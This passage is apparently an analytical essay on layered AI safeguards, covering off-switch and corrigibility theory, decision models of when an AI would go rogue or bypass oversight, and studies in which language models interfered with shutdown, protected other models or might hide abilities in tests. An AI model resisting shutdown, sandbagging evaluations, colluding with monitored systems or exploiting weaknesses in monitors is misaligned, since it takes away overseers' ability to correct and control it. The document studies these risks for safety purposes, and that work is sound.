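Another commenter objects that safety engineers use defence in depth because even an excellent barrier may fail, not to justify weak ones. OscarD replies that budgets are limited, so somebody has to choose between a few strong layers and many weaker ones. Both points are fair, but OscarD's matters more for AI developers, who can add another software check far more cheaply than they can prove one barrier sound.

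An added component can even weaken a system. Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* gives the example of the Enigma, a German cipher machine. In 1926 its designers added a reflector that sent each letter back through the machine's wheels. The reflector made the cipher more complicated, but it also prevented the machine from ever encoding a letter as itself, which greatly helped codebreakers.

Weak layers have some value against a planner. OscarD notes that they can delay an attacker, use up its resources and warn the defenders. The warning may be the most useful part. If the first failed attempt leads to a shutdown, an AI that knows nothing about the four layers has only a one-in-10,000 chance of getting through, which is the full benefit of the product rule. This requires that the layers are independent, that somebody acts on the alarm and that the AI can't study the layers beforehand.

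Defenders also have to decide which routes to protect. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) found that defenders with a limited budget should concentrate it on the sites where it does the most good if the threat is chance, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is a strategic opponent. This is compatible with OscarD's advice, because an attacker can choose between sites but has to get through every layer on the route it takes. An AI developer could follow both by putting one strong barrier on every route to serious harm before adding weak ones to any of them.

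### Does correlation still matter?

A reader of Foom, an online magazine about AI, raised a more sweeping objection in response to its article on Dung and Mai's comparison of alignment techniques. The reader wrote that studying correlated failures "doesn't matter when you have an intelligent adversary", because the adversary can make failures coincide that normally wouldn't. The reader thought AI safety should learn only from fields that face intelligent opponents, but granted that the analysis might help with current systems. The article's author accepted the criticism as valid.

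An adversary can make redundant safeguards fail at the same time. Popov (2017), in *Models of Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Under Cyber-Attacks*, modelled attacks on protection software with two different channels. In his model, the system could be more than ten times less reliable when attacks on the channels were synchronised than when they were independent.

But an adversary can't exploit a weakness that doesn't exist, so it still matters whether two layers are weak in the same places. Suppose the two layers in the earlier worked example, which each failed on half of the hard occasions and 0.1% of the rest, are now safeguards around an AI that can choose its occasion:

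| Hard occasions | Both fail, if occasions arise by chance | Both fail, if the AI chooses the worst occasion |
|---|---|---|
| The same for both safeguards | 0.25% | 25% |
| Different for each safeguard | 0.0011% | 0.05% |

Both designs are much riskier when the AI chooses the occasion. But in this example, giving the safeguards different weaknesses reduces the risk by a factor of 500 when the AI chooses, compared with about 230 when occasions arise by chance. That benefit would disappear if the AI could find even one kind of occasion that was hard for both safeguards, so developers have a strong reason to look for such occasions before the AI does.

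Littlewood and Strigini reach a similarly mixed conclusion about copies of the same system. They consider the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find one another's addresses. Any one of them was meant to be enough. Having 13 is excellent protection against local fires and floods. It also helps if an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, since guessing 13 passwords takes about 13 times the effort. But it hardly helps if all the servers share a defect, and it is a disadvantage if corrupting one server can corrupt the whole set, because the attacker has more places to start.

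They recommend *tailored diversity*, which means choosing layers for their known strengths so that each is strongest against the threats most likely to get past the others. This requires developers to measure how each layer performs against each type of attack, because an overall average hides the differences.

Suppose one detector misses 1% of data thefts and 40% of acts of sabotage, while another misses 50% of thefts and 2% of acts of sabotage. If the two types of attack are equally common, the detectors miss about 21% and 26% of attacks overall, so neither looks impressive alone. But the pair misses an attack only when both detectors miss it, so it misses at most 1% of thefts and 2% of acts of sabotage, however closely the detectors' errors are correlated.

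Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control the mix of attacks. An attacker in this example could always choose sabotage, but the pair of detectors would still miss at most 2% of a typical sample. The attacker could do better only by identifying the specific acts that both detectors miss. Finer categories make it easier for developers to find those acts first. Correlation analysis therefore remains useful against a planner, as long as developers use it to look for the worst case as well as the average.

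### Niceness as the first line of defence

Another response to systems that can plan is to avoid building hostile ones. In *Niceness is the first line of defense* (2017), a page on the technical explainer site Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI alignment researchers, argues that developers of any advanced AI should first build it so that it doesn't want to hurt people. He treats other measures, such as keeping the AI off the internet, as backstops. Designers should begin by imagining that the backstops don't exist, so that they aren't distracted from getting the AI's goals right.

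Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* extends this into a rule that an AI and its operators should never come into conflict. If the AI has an off-switch, for example, designers should think first about how to make the AI want the switch to exist, and only later about how to guard it.

Everything an AI does follows from choices its designers made. If they run a program that searches for ways to hurt them, they have already made a mistake, even if the program finds nothing. They are also wasting computing power on a search they don't want to succeed.

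The other reason is that designers can't be confident of blocking every harmful strategy. If the plan is that "the AI searches, but doesn't find anything", they have to anticipate everything a possibly superhuman system might consider, and they can only list strategies that people can think of.

Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* separates three ways of preventing harm. *Direction* means the AI wants to do the right thing. *Limitation* means it doesn't think or act in areas where its goals aren't reliable. *Opposition* means people try to stop it from succeeding at something harmful. Physical constraints are a form of opposition. The page mentions a "big red lever" that would cut off all the electricity, which it describes as strictly a fallback that might add a little safety.

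This is a good argument against relying on the lever, but it doesn't make the lever worthless. Yudkowsky himself thinks it would be wise to keep an AI under development off the internet, however safe its design seems. He compares such measures to the containment building around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build even though they don't intend the core to melt. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half the core melted, and the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material.

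The argument about imagination shows that designers can't be sure a barrier has no flaws, but not that every barrier has a flaw the AI will find. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI is a hostile planner, and an independent 50% chance that the barrier is flawed. The barrier then cuts the risk from 20% to at most 10%. That is still far too high for a catastrophe, so Yudkowsky is right that the barrier doesn't make the AI acceptable, but a switch that at least halves the risk is well worth installing.

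The rule against building hostile systems is also hard to apply, because developers may not know that they have broken it. They are more likely to train a hostile AI that they mistakenly believe is safe than to build one knowingly. They need a backstop for that mistake, and if the AI tests it, the attempt may be their first sign that something is wrong. Yudkowsky says that operators should be astonished by an escape attempt and look for the assumption that failed.

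He also calls implementing the principle a "major open problem", partly because an AI pursuing almost any goal may have a reason to avoid being switched off. Until somebody solves that problem, developers can't cite an AI's good motivations as a reason to leave out the barrier.

### How each layer changes the AI's choice

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats motivations and barriers as two influences on the same decision. He calls them *motivation control* and *option control*. In his account, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option seems better to it than its best alternative. A simple way to write this is

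P × S + (1 − P) × F − I > N

Here P is the AI's estimate of its chance of succeeding if it goes rogue. S is the value it places on success, F is the value it places on failure, and I is how much it dislikes the methods it would have to use. N is the value of its best cooperative option.

Motivation shaping can lower S by making the AI less ambitious, lower F by making it more averse to failure, raise I by giving it stronger inhibitions, and raise N by making it more content to cooperate. Barriers mainly lower P.

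Suppose S is 100, F is −20, I is 5 and N is 10. The AI will go rogue if it thinks its chance of success, P, is above about 29%. Suppose also that training can halve S to 50, which raises that threshold to 50%, and a barrier can lower P from 80% to 40%.

| Safeguards | AI's estimated chance of success | Chance needed for it to go rogue | Does it go rogue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80% | 29% | Yes |
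| Barrier only | 40% | 29% | Yes |
| Training only | 80% | 50% | Yes |
| Both | 40% | 50% | No |

The two safeguards are sufficient only together. The product rule can't represent this kind of benefit because it treats each layer as working or failing on its own. Brown and Cox make a related point about deterrence, which has no role in ordinary safety analysis but is important in security.

Deterrence depends on the AI's own estimate of its chance of success, so an overconfident AI might attack a sound barrier, which would then have to stop it. A barrier also deters less if the AI is extremely ambitious. If S were 10,000, the AI would go rogue if it put its chance of success above about 0.35%, and few barriers could keep its estimate that low. A barrier therefore deters best when training has at least partly worked.

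Developers can also raise N by making cooperation more rewarding, such as by promising an AI something it values if it reports its own misalignment. In the earlier example, increasing N from 10 to 40 would raise the original threshold from 29% to 54%, so the barrier would be enough without the change in training. Carlsmith discusses several difficulties with such offers, including that the AI might not believe them and that developers might not know what it wants. He is much warier of threatening an AI with punishment, for both moral and practical reasons.

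### Why barriers matter most before superintelligence

Carlsmith recommends using motivation control and option control "to the fullest degree you can", but he expects barriers to be most useful for AIs that are not yet superintelligent. His main reason is that more advanced AIs might use strategies that people could neither think of beforehand nor recognise in progress. People would then be unable to block those strategies in advance or stop them once they were under way.

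Even when people can recognise harm, they may not look in the right place or respond in time. If they check a random 10% of an AI's actions, and a harmful plan takes three actions, they have a 73% chance of checking none of them. Carlsmith thinks trusted AI monitors with plenty of computing power could greatly reduce this problem, since they are faster and cheaper than people.

The monitors for a superintelligent AI would probably need superhuman abilities too. If they were untrustworthy, they might cooperate with the AI they were supposed to watch. Developers can't avoid this problem by restricting the AI's abilities, because an AI much worse than people at some important kind of thinking isn't superintelligent.

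The same reasoning applies to the limit of pB. A more capable AI can place demands on the barrier that its designers never considered, so pB can rise even if the barrier hasn't changed. Physical limits with few connections to the AI should be less vulnerable to this than software, but they still depend on people to install and maintain them.

Carlsmith proposes using barriers while AIs are weak enough for them to work, and having those AIs help with research on motivation control. Developers could then give the next generation better motivations and use its help to build stronger barriers. He agrees with Bostrom that heavy reliance on barriers should be temporary, but he is willing to rely on them heavily at first, which Yudkowsky is not.

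The plan lets developers learn from weaker systems, but it also requires them to know when a system has become capable enough to get past a barrier. *Stress-testing*, in which a team or another AI tries to defeat the barrier, provides some evidence. If an escape would take five steps, testers can safely try each step separately. But even if the testers fail, the AI might still find a way past the barrier that they missed. An AI might also hide its abilities during tests.

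## Can one layer weaken the other?

Testers can find out whether an AI gets past a barrier, but the barrier may also change what the AI tries to do. In Carlsmith's account, barriers make going rogue less likely to succeed, but they can also make cooperation less attractive, because people can switch off a cooperative AI too. Developers who trust a fail-safe may also take less care over everything else.

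### Why an off-switch creates a conflict

An AI has a reason to avoid shutdown if it has a goal that it can't pursue while it is off, even if it has no survival instinct. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

A more sensitive fail-safe gives an AI a stronger reason to interfere with it. Suppose the AI's remaining work is worth 100 by its own measure, and there is a 5% chance that someone will press the off-switch. Disabling the switch is then worth 5 to the AI. If greater sensitivity causes false alarms that raise the chance to 20%, disabling the switch is worth 20.

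*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an early version of the pairing. Nobody fully understands the AI's motives, so a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the slightest hint of betrayal. Armstrong points out that the AI can still misbehave if it first takes control of the explosives, the detonator or the person, which he thought would be only slightly harder for an extremely intelligent system.

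His answer was to adjust the AI's *utility function*, the rule that scores each possible outcome, so that the AI is indifferent to the explosion. An indifferent AI might still turn on people, but it probably wouldn't disarm the explosives first, because that would complicate its plan for no gain. Motivation shaping is used here only to keep the physical layer working if the AI's goals are bad, not to make those goals good.

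Armstrong assumed that designers could read and edit the utility function, which nobody can do with today's trained models. Developers would have to train the indifference into a model, so it would be as hard to verify as any other disposition.

### Corrigibility

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) examines indifference as part of a broader problem. It defines an AI as corrigible if it meets four conditions: (1) it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off; (2) it doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers; (3) it tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage; and (4) it preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds new systems. A physical layer needs the last two as much as the first, because switches wear out and new equipment may not be connected to them.

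The researchers began with an AI that pursues its normal goal until someone presses a shutdown button, after which it gets a fixed reward for shutting down. If normal work is worth 10 to the AI and shutting down is worth 8, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 12, it has a reason to get the button pressed, possibly by doing something alarming. A reward of exactly 10 removes both incentives, but only until the value the AI expects from normal work changes.

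Armstrong's method keeps the two values equal by continually adjusting the reward. Soares and colleagues proved that an AI built this way shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it won't give up any reward to make a press more or less likely.

However, an indifferent AI will also give up nothing to keep the button working. In one example, an AI writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site wouldn't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey the shutdown command. An indifferent AI might also leave a power switch alone but connect a new rack of computers to a different supply for convenience.

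The other flaw is that, before the button is pressed, the AI plans as though nobody will ever press it. Suppose it gets 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 on average. But if the AI builds an arm that presses its own button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the AI values this plan at 10. It would arrange its own shutdown whenever it had bad luck, and its operators would see repeated spurious trips.

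Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements. They wrote that failure to make an AI corrigible seemed reason enough to give up on a project. They also thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot" and rely on restraining it, which they compared to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. But developers may build such a system without knowing it, which is also the answer to co-author Yudkowsky's later version of the argument.

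### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to give an AI a positive reason to keep its off switch. The AI wants whatever the person wants but is unsure what that is, so it treats the person's decision to press the switch as evidence.

The AI has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or press the switch.

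Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average. If the person judges perfectly, they allow the action only if it is good, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, and the AI does better by leaving the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfect judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad.

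People make mistakes, though. If the judge errs at rate e in both directions, the good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e

Deferring beats acting only while e, the chance that the person overseeing the AI is wrong, is below 0.3, which is the AI's estimate of the chance that its action is bad. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the limit always equals this estimate, so an AI defers only to someone it thinks is wrong less often than it is.

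| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | The AI defers if the judge's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.1% |

Of the judge's two kinds of mistake, only unnecessary stops, which also try operators' patience, can make bypassing the switch worthwhile for the AI. If the judge wrongly allowed some bad actions but never stopped a good one, deferring would still be at least as good as acting, because the AI would have taken those bad actions anyway. In the 70% case, with no wrong approvals, the AI keeps deferring until the judge blocks about 43% of good actions. In the 99% case, it stops deferring when the judge blocks about 1%.

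*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) bases its main objection on errors like these. In its example, an assistant called Rob is considering whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants. Rob does better to book without asking if the chance that her answer is misleading is more than about 1.2%.

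The game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. Neth argues that it instead requires them to give the AI sensible initial beliefs about those preferences, which is equally hard. An AI with strange beliefs could confidently ignore the switch. He adds that the proof assumes the AI maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs perfectly, which real systems may not do.

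*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people judge imperfectly, an AI will still leave its off-switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what they want. But designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI with too little confidence in its choices becomes less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't defer to the child by offering an off-switch.

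Their model is also limited, as they acknowledge, because the AI can learn about human preferences only from the person's decision. If it could learn about them in another way, it might disable the switch, study the question and then decide for itself.

The most important assumption for the pairing is that the AI wants what the person wants. An AI with different goals has no reason to care whether a person would approve, and in practice neither does one that is 99.9% sure a harmful action is good. The incentive to defer is weakest when motivation shaping has failed, so developers shouldn't count that incentive as a separate layer. A switch that the AI can't bypass removes the option of acting without permission, whatever the AI believes. But the AI could still try to mislead the judge, which would raise e.

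### Agents with no preference for a longer run

Thornley (2024) explains in *The shutdown problem* why useful AIs may be hard to shut down. He proves that, under conditions that look fairly harmless, an agent that prefers its shutdown button pressed or unpressed will try to cause or prevent a press accordingly. Further theorems suggest that agents that discriminate between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to influence whether the button is pressed later. This creates an awkward trade-off for developers, who want patience in an AI that works on long projects.

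Thornley's proposed solution is to train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well in both short and long runs, but has no preference between them. It therefore has no reason to give up anything for extra time.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds. Each grid had a button that delayed the end of the game. The training rewarded agents for choosing short and long games equally often, and for collecting as many coins as they could in the time available. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

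Thorstad's main objection is that this wastes opportunities. If the long game offered 100 coins and the short one offered 1, an ordinary agent would always choose the long game, while a neutral agent would choose it half the time and average about 50 coins. An AI indifferent to extra time will sometimes abandon valuable work that it could easily have finished. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs in this way from the ordinary meaning of the word. The loss would matter less if people set the length of each task and the AI couldn't change it.

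Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems show a risk of catastrophe. His dog would rather eat something off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep running and still obey an urgent request to stop, because it cares about the request or takes it as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. Thornley shows that it is hard to make an AI that always does what people want, but it doesn't follow that the AI would ignore an emphatic warning about a catastrophe.

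This is a fair criticism of the step from the theorems to catastrophe, and it offers some reassurance about ordinary mistakes. But it relies on the AI caring about people's wishes or judgement. A physical fail-safe exists for cases where the AI may not care, so developers can't assume it will behave like the obedient dog when they decide whether the switch needs protection.

A more unusual proposal is to make an AI want shutdown. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that such an AI would serve as a tripwire, since it would switch itself off once it worked out how to escape human control. The obvious danger, described by Soares and colleagues, is that an AI that can't reach its own switch might threaten people until they press it. This problem is less serious than it looks, according to the paper. However, a physical layer could make it worse by keeping the switch out of the AI's reach.

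### Do current models interfere with shutdown?

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) tested thirteen language models in more than 100,000 trials. Partway through a simple task, the models received a warning that the computer was about to shut down. Some interfered with the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to.

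How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction about shutdown. When the user's message told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

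The models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, than when it was in the user's message. This is worrying because developers often put safety rules in the system prompt.

Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous. The models had been told both to finish the task and to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing it. When the researchers made the priority clear and explained how to comply, three leading models stopped resisting entirely. Thorstad reports that they also complied when told they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is hard to reconcile with a strong drive for self-preservation.

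A small replication supports both sides' measurements. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which trains people in AI safety, a participant ran the original test on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model interfered in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23% in the original study. With instructions modelled on Google DeepMind's, it interfered in none of 100 runs. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the project covered only one model.

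The ambiguity explanation is probably right for most of this behaviour, but it is only partly reassuring. The switch is disabled whether the model acted to survive or to finish some arithmetic, and the theoretical argument requires only a task that shutdown would interrupt. Clear instructions work only if the model gives them priority, so they are part of the motivation layer. The models in these tests are also now more than a year old, and none of the tests involved a task in which continuing would cause serious harm.

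Palisade Research, which ran the original experiments, then tested the same idea with a robot dog. Its paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a language model that controlled the dog and had to patrol a room containing a big red shutdown button. In 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behaviour in simulation but didn't eliminate it. With only ten trials on the real robot, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

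Pressing the dog's physical button triggered a shutdown through software that the AI could access, rather than cutting the power directly. The button therefore fails the hardware test, as do the switches in the other experiments. These studies provide evidence about motivation and software controls, but not about physical constraints. If the button had physically disconnected the battery from the motors, nothing the AI did in software could have kept the dog walking, though the AI might still have tried to keep people away from the button.

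An AI may also interfere to protect another AI. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggested that the cause might be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents" or imitation of human behaviour in the training data. Whatever the cause, an AI monitor with this tendency would make a poor trigger, because it might hesitate to report another AI if it knew that reporting it would lead to shutdown. Developers could test for this by comparing a monitor's reports when it does and doesn't know the consequences.

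### How redundancy changes people's behaviour

A second layer can backfire even if the AI never reacts to it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. He identified three ways redundancy can reduce security: common-mode error, shirking and overcompensation.

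In *common-mode error*, an added part creates a new way for the whole system to fail. An extra guard may be a thief or an assassin. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. If each guard has a one-in-1,000 chance of being a traitor, the chance of having at least one traitor is about 1% with ten guards and 9.5% with a hundred. Similarly, each monitor around an AI needs access to the AI's work and perhaps the power to pause it, so every new monitor is another component that an attacker, or the AI itself, could corrupt. A force limiter adds much less of this risk because it has no access to anything else.

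*Shirking* happens when people work less carefully because they expect others to catch their mistakes. Two independent reviewers who each catch 90% of problems would together miss 1%. If each relaxes and catches only 65%, they will together miss about 12%, which is worse than the 10% one careful reviewer would miss alone. The team that trains an AI may relax because it knows about the power switch, and the engineers responsible for the switch may relax because the AI has excellent alignment scores. Giving each team a target it must meet without counting the other's work would make this less likely.

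*Overcompensation* means taking more risks because a system seems safer. Each joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals. The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could stiffen the seals. The manufacturer nevertheless recommended launching, writing that the second seal would work if the first did not. Both seals in one joint failed, and seven astronauts died.

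A barrier that stops 90% of an AI system's harmful acts makes the system ten times safer if nothing else changes. If the developer responds by releasing a model that attempts ten times as many harmful acts, the benefit disappears, and if it attempts even more, the system is less safe than before. Something similar happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, where staff relied on isolation and ran models without some of their usual safeguards.

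We have little evidence of how often these effects occur. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a simple security system as it gains guards, and the results support two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how strong the effect is among real guards or engineers. Sagan's list is more useful as a set of things to check than as a reason to remove a layer.

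### Hidden faults and complexity

A working backup can also hide a fault, as the Therac-20's interlocks did. Either layer of an AI's protection can hide faults in the other. If a barrier blocks harmful acts without alerting anyone, developers may never learn that the AI attempts them. They may also fail to notice that the power switch has stopped working if the AI behaves well for years.

If a device develops hidden faults at an average rate λ, and staff test and repair it at intervals of T, it is out of order for about λT/2 of the time. A switch that breaks about once in ten years is out of order about 5% of the time if staff test it every year, but only about 0.4% if they test it every month. Testing a switch twice as often therefore reduces this time as much as building one that breaks half as often.

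Records of when a fail-safe triggers can reveal hidden faults in the AI's motivations, but developers should be careful about using them for training. If they penalise a model each time it sets off an alarm, it may learn to avoid harmful acts, or it may learn only to avoid the alarm. In the second case, both layers would appear to be working, but the alarm would be less likely to catch harmful acts. Developers would be more likely to notice this if they kept at least one detector out of training.

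In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which influenced Sagan, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued more broadly that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems where parts interact in ways operators can't foresee and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. He also argued that safety devices can contribute to these accidents by adding more interactions. In 1966, at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, a metal plate that designers had added late as a safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, melting part of the fuel.

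The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. A company that surrounds an AI with monitors, filters and automatic restarts may build a system that nobody can predict in an emergency. For instance, one program might restart a model that another has just stopped.

Critics of Perrow point out that some organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, have run complex and fast-moving systems with few serious accidents. His theory is also hard to disprove, since a long safe record may only mean that the accident hasn't happened yet. Still, his argument is a reason to prefer simple physical limits over elaborate software safeguards. A contactor in a power line interacts with very little, and engineers can work out in advance what will happen when it opens.

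### Do safety measures let AI become more dangerous?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's 2024 paper *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* takes overcompensation to its extreme. The three philosophers imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up when she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her would do more harm than good. They argue that safety measures may similarly delay an AI failure until the AI is more powerful and the harm is greater.

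| Premise | For the climber | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Certain failure | She will fall | A safety failure will occur |
| Getting worse | A higher fall is expected to do more harm | A failure of a more powerful AI is expected to do more harm |
| Comparison | With chalk, she is expected to fall from higher up | With safety measures, AI is expected to be more powerful when it first fails |
| Common decency | Don't do what you expect to make things worse | The same |

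If all four premises are true, people shouldn't provide safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. They present the argument as a kind of philosophical puzzle, in which apparently sound reasoning leads to an implausible conclusion, but they find it hard to refute.

One reply is *mitigation*, which means limiting the damage when something fails. Physical fail-safes are an example, and the philosophers' main answer to them is *bottlenecking*. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, such as the people who write rules, the programmers who write safety code and the devices that cut the power, and each can realistically be only so reliable. If the potential damage keeps growing and reliability can't keep up, mitigation will eventually be inadequate.

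They add that mitigation can make the timing of failures less predictable, which raises the average damage if each further year of delay adds more damage than the last. Suppose the damage is the square of the number of years before the failure, so a failure after exactly ten years does 100 units of damage. If mitigation makes the failure equally likely to come after five years or fifteen, the average delay is still ten years, but the average damage rises to 125.

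Bottlenecking is a weaker objection to two layers than to one, because two layers that share few faults can be much more reliable than either alone. Cappelen and colleagues in effect give a reason to think that C, the probability of a common fault, can never reach zero. That is plausible, but a second layer can still help a great deal when C is above zero.

Over a long enough period, even a small constant risk makes failure likely. A 1% annual risk adds up to about 63% over a century. If people instead halve the risk every year, starting from 1%, the total stays below 2% forever. So failure is certain only if the risk stops falling fast enough while people keep running ever more powerful systems. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve so quickly, because each step towards perfection is harder than the last. They may be right, but their doubt makes failure a serious possibility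 rather than a certainty.

The difference greatly affects their conclusion. Suppose a failure would do 10 units of harm without safety measures and 100 with them, because the AI would be more powerful by then. If failure is certain either way, the measures increase the harm tenfold. If they reduce the chance of ever having a failure to 5%, the expected harm falls from 10 to 5. In this example, the measures are worthwhile as long as that chance stays below 10%.

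*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also gives reasons to doubt that catastrophe is inevitable. An AI with bad goals may lack the permissions to act on them, developers may never release a dangerous capability, and people may contain a serious failure. Even a widespread disaster could leave enough people, knowledge and infrastructure to recover. Cappelen and colleagues concede that nobody can be sure of an AI Armageddon, since a superintelligent system might ignore humanity.

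The comparison premise is weakest for physical limits. A cap on a robot's force or on a data centre's outgoing traffic is more like a short rope tying a climber to the ground than like chalk that helps her go higher. It limits how much harm the AI can do, however capable it becomes, as long as the cap holds and nobody loosens it. The philosophers accept something close to this. They say handles fixed to the rock face could be a great idea because the climber could grab them to slow her fall, even though they would also help her climb.

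A fail-safe can also let developers learn from a failure without the harm it would have caused. If a limit stops an AI from doing something harmful and developers investigate, they learn about the fault while the system is still relatively weak. This works only if they treat the event as a warning. A company that takes each successful stop as proof that its safeguards work, and builds a more powerful model on that basis, is using the fail-safe to justify taking more risk.

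Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which will bring dangerous systems sooner. They are right that this could happen. Good alignment scores could have the same effect as a good fail-safe, so the problem applies to both layers. Developers can reduce it by deciding in advance what evidence they need before they train or release a more capable model, and by not counting the mere presence of a fail-safe as evidence.
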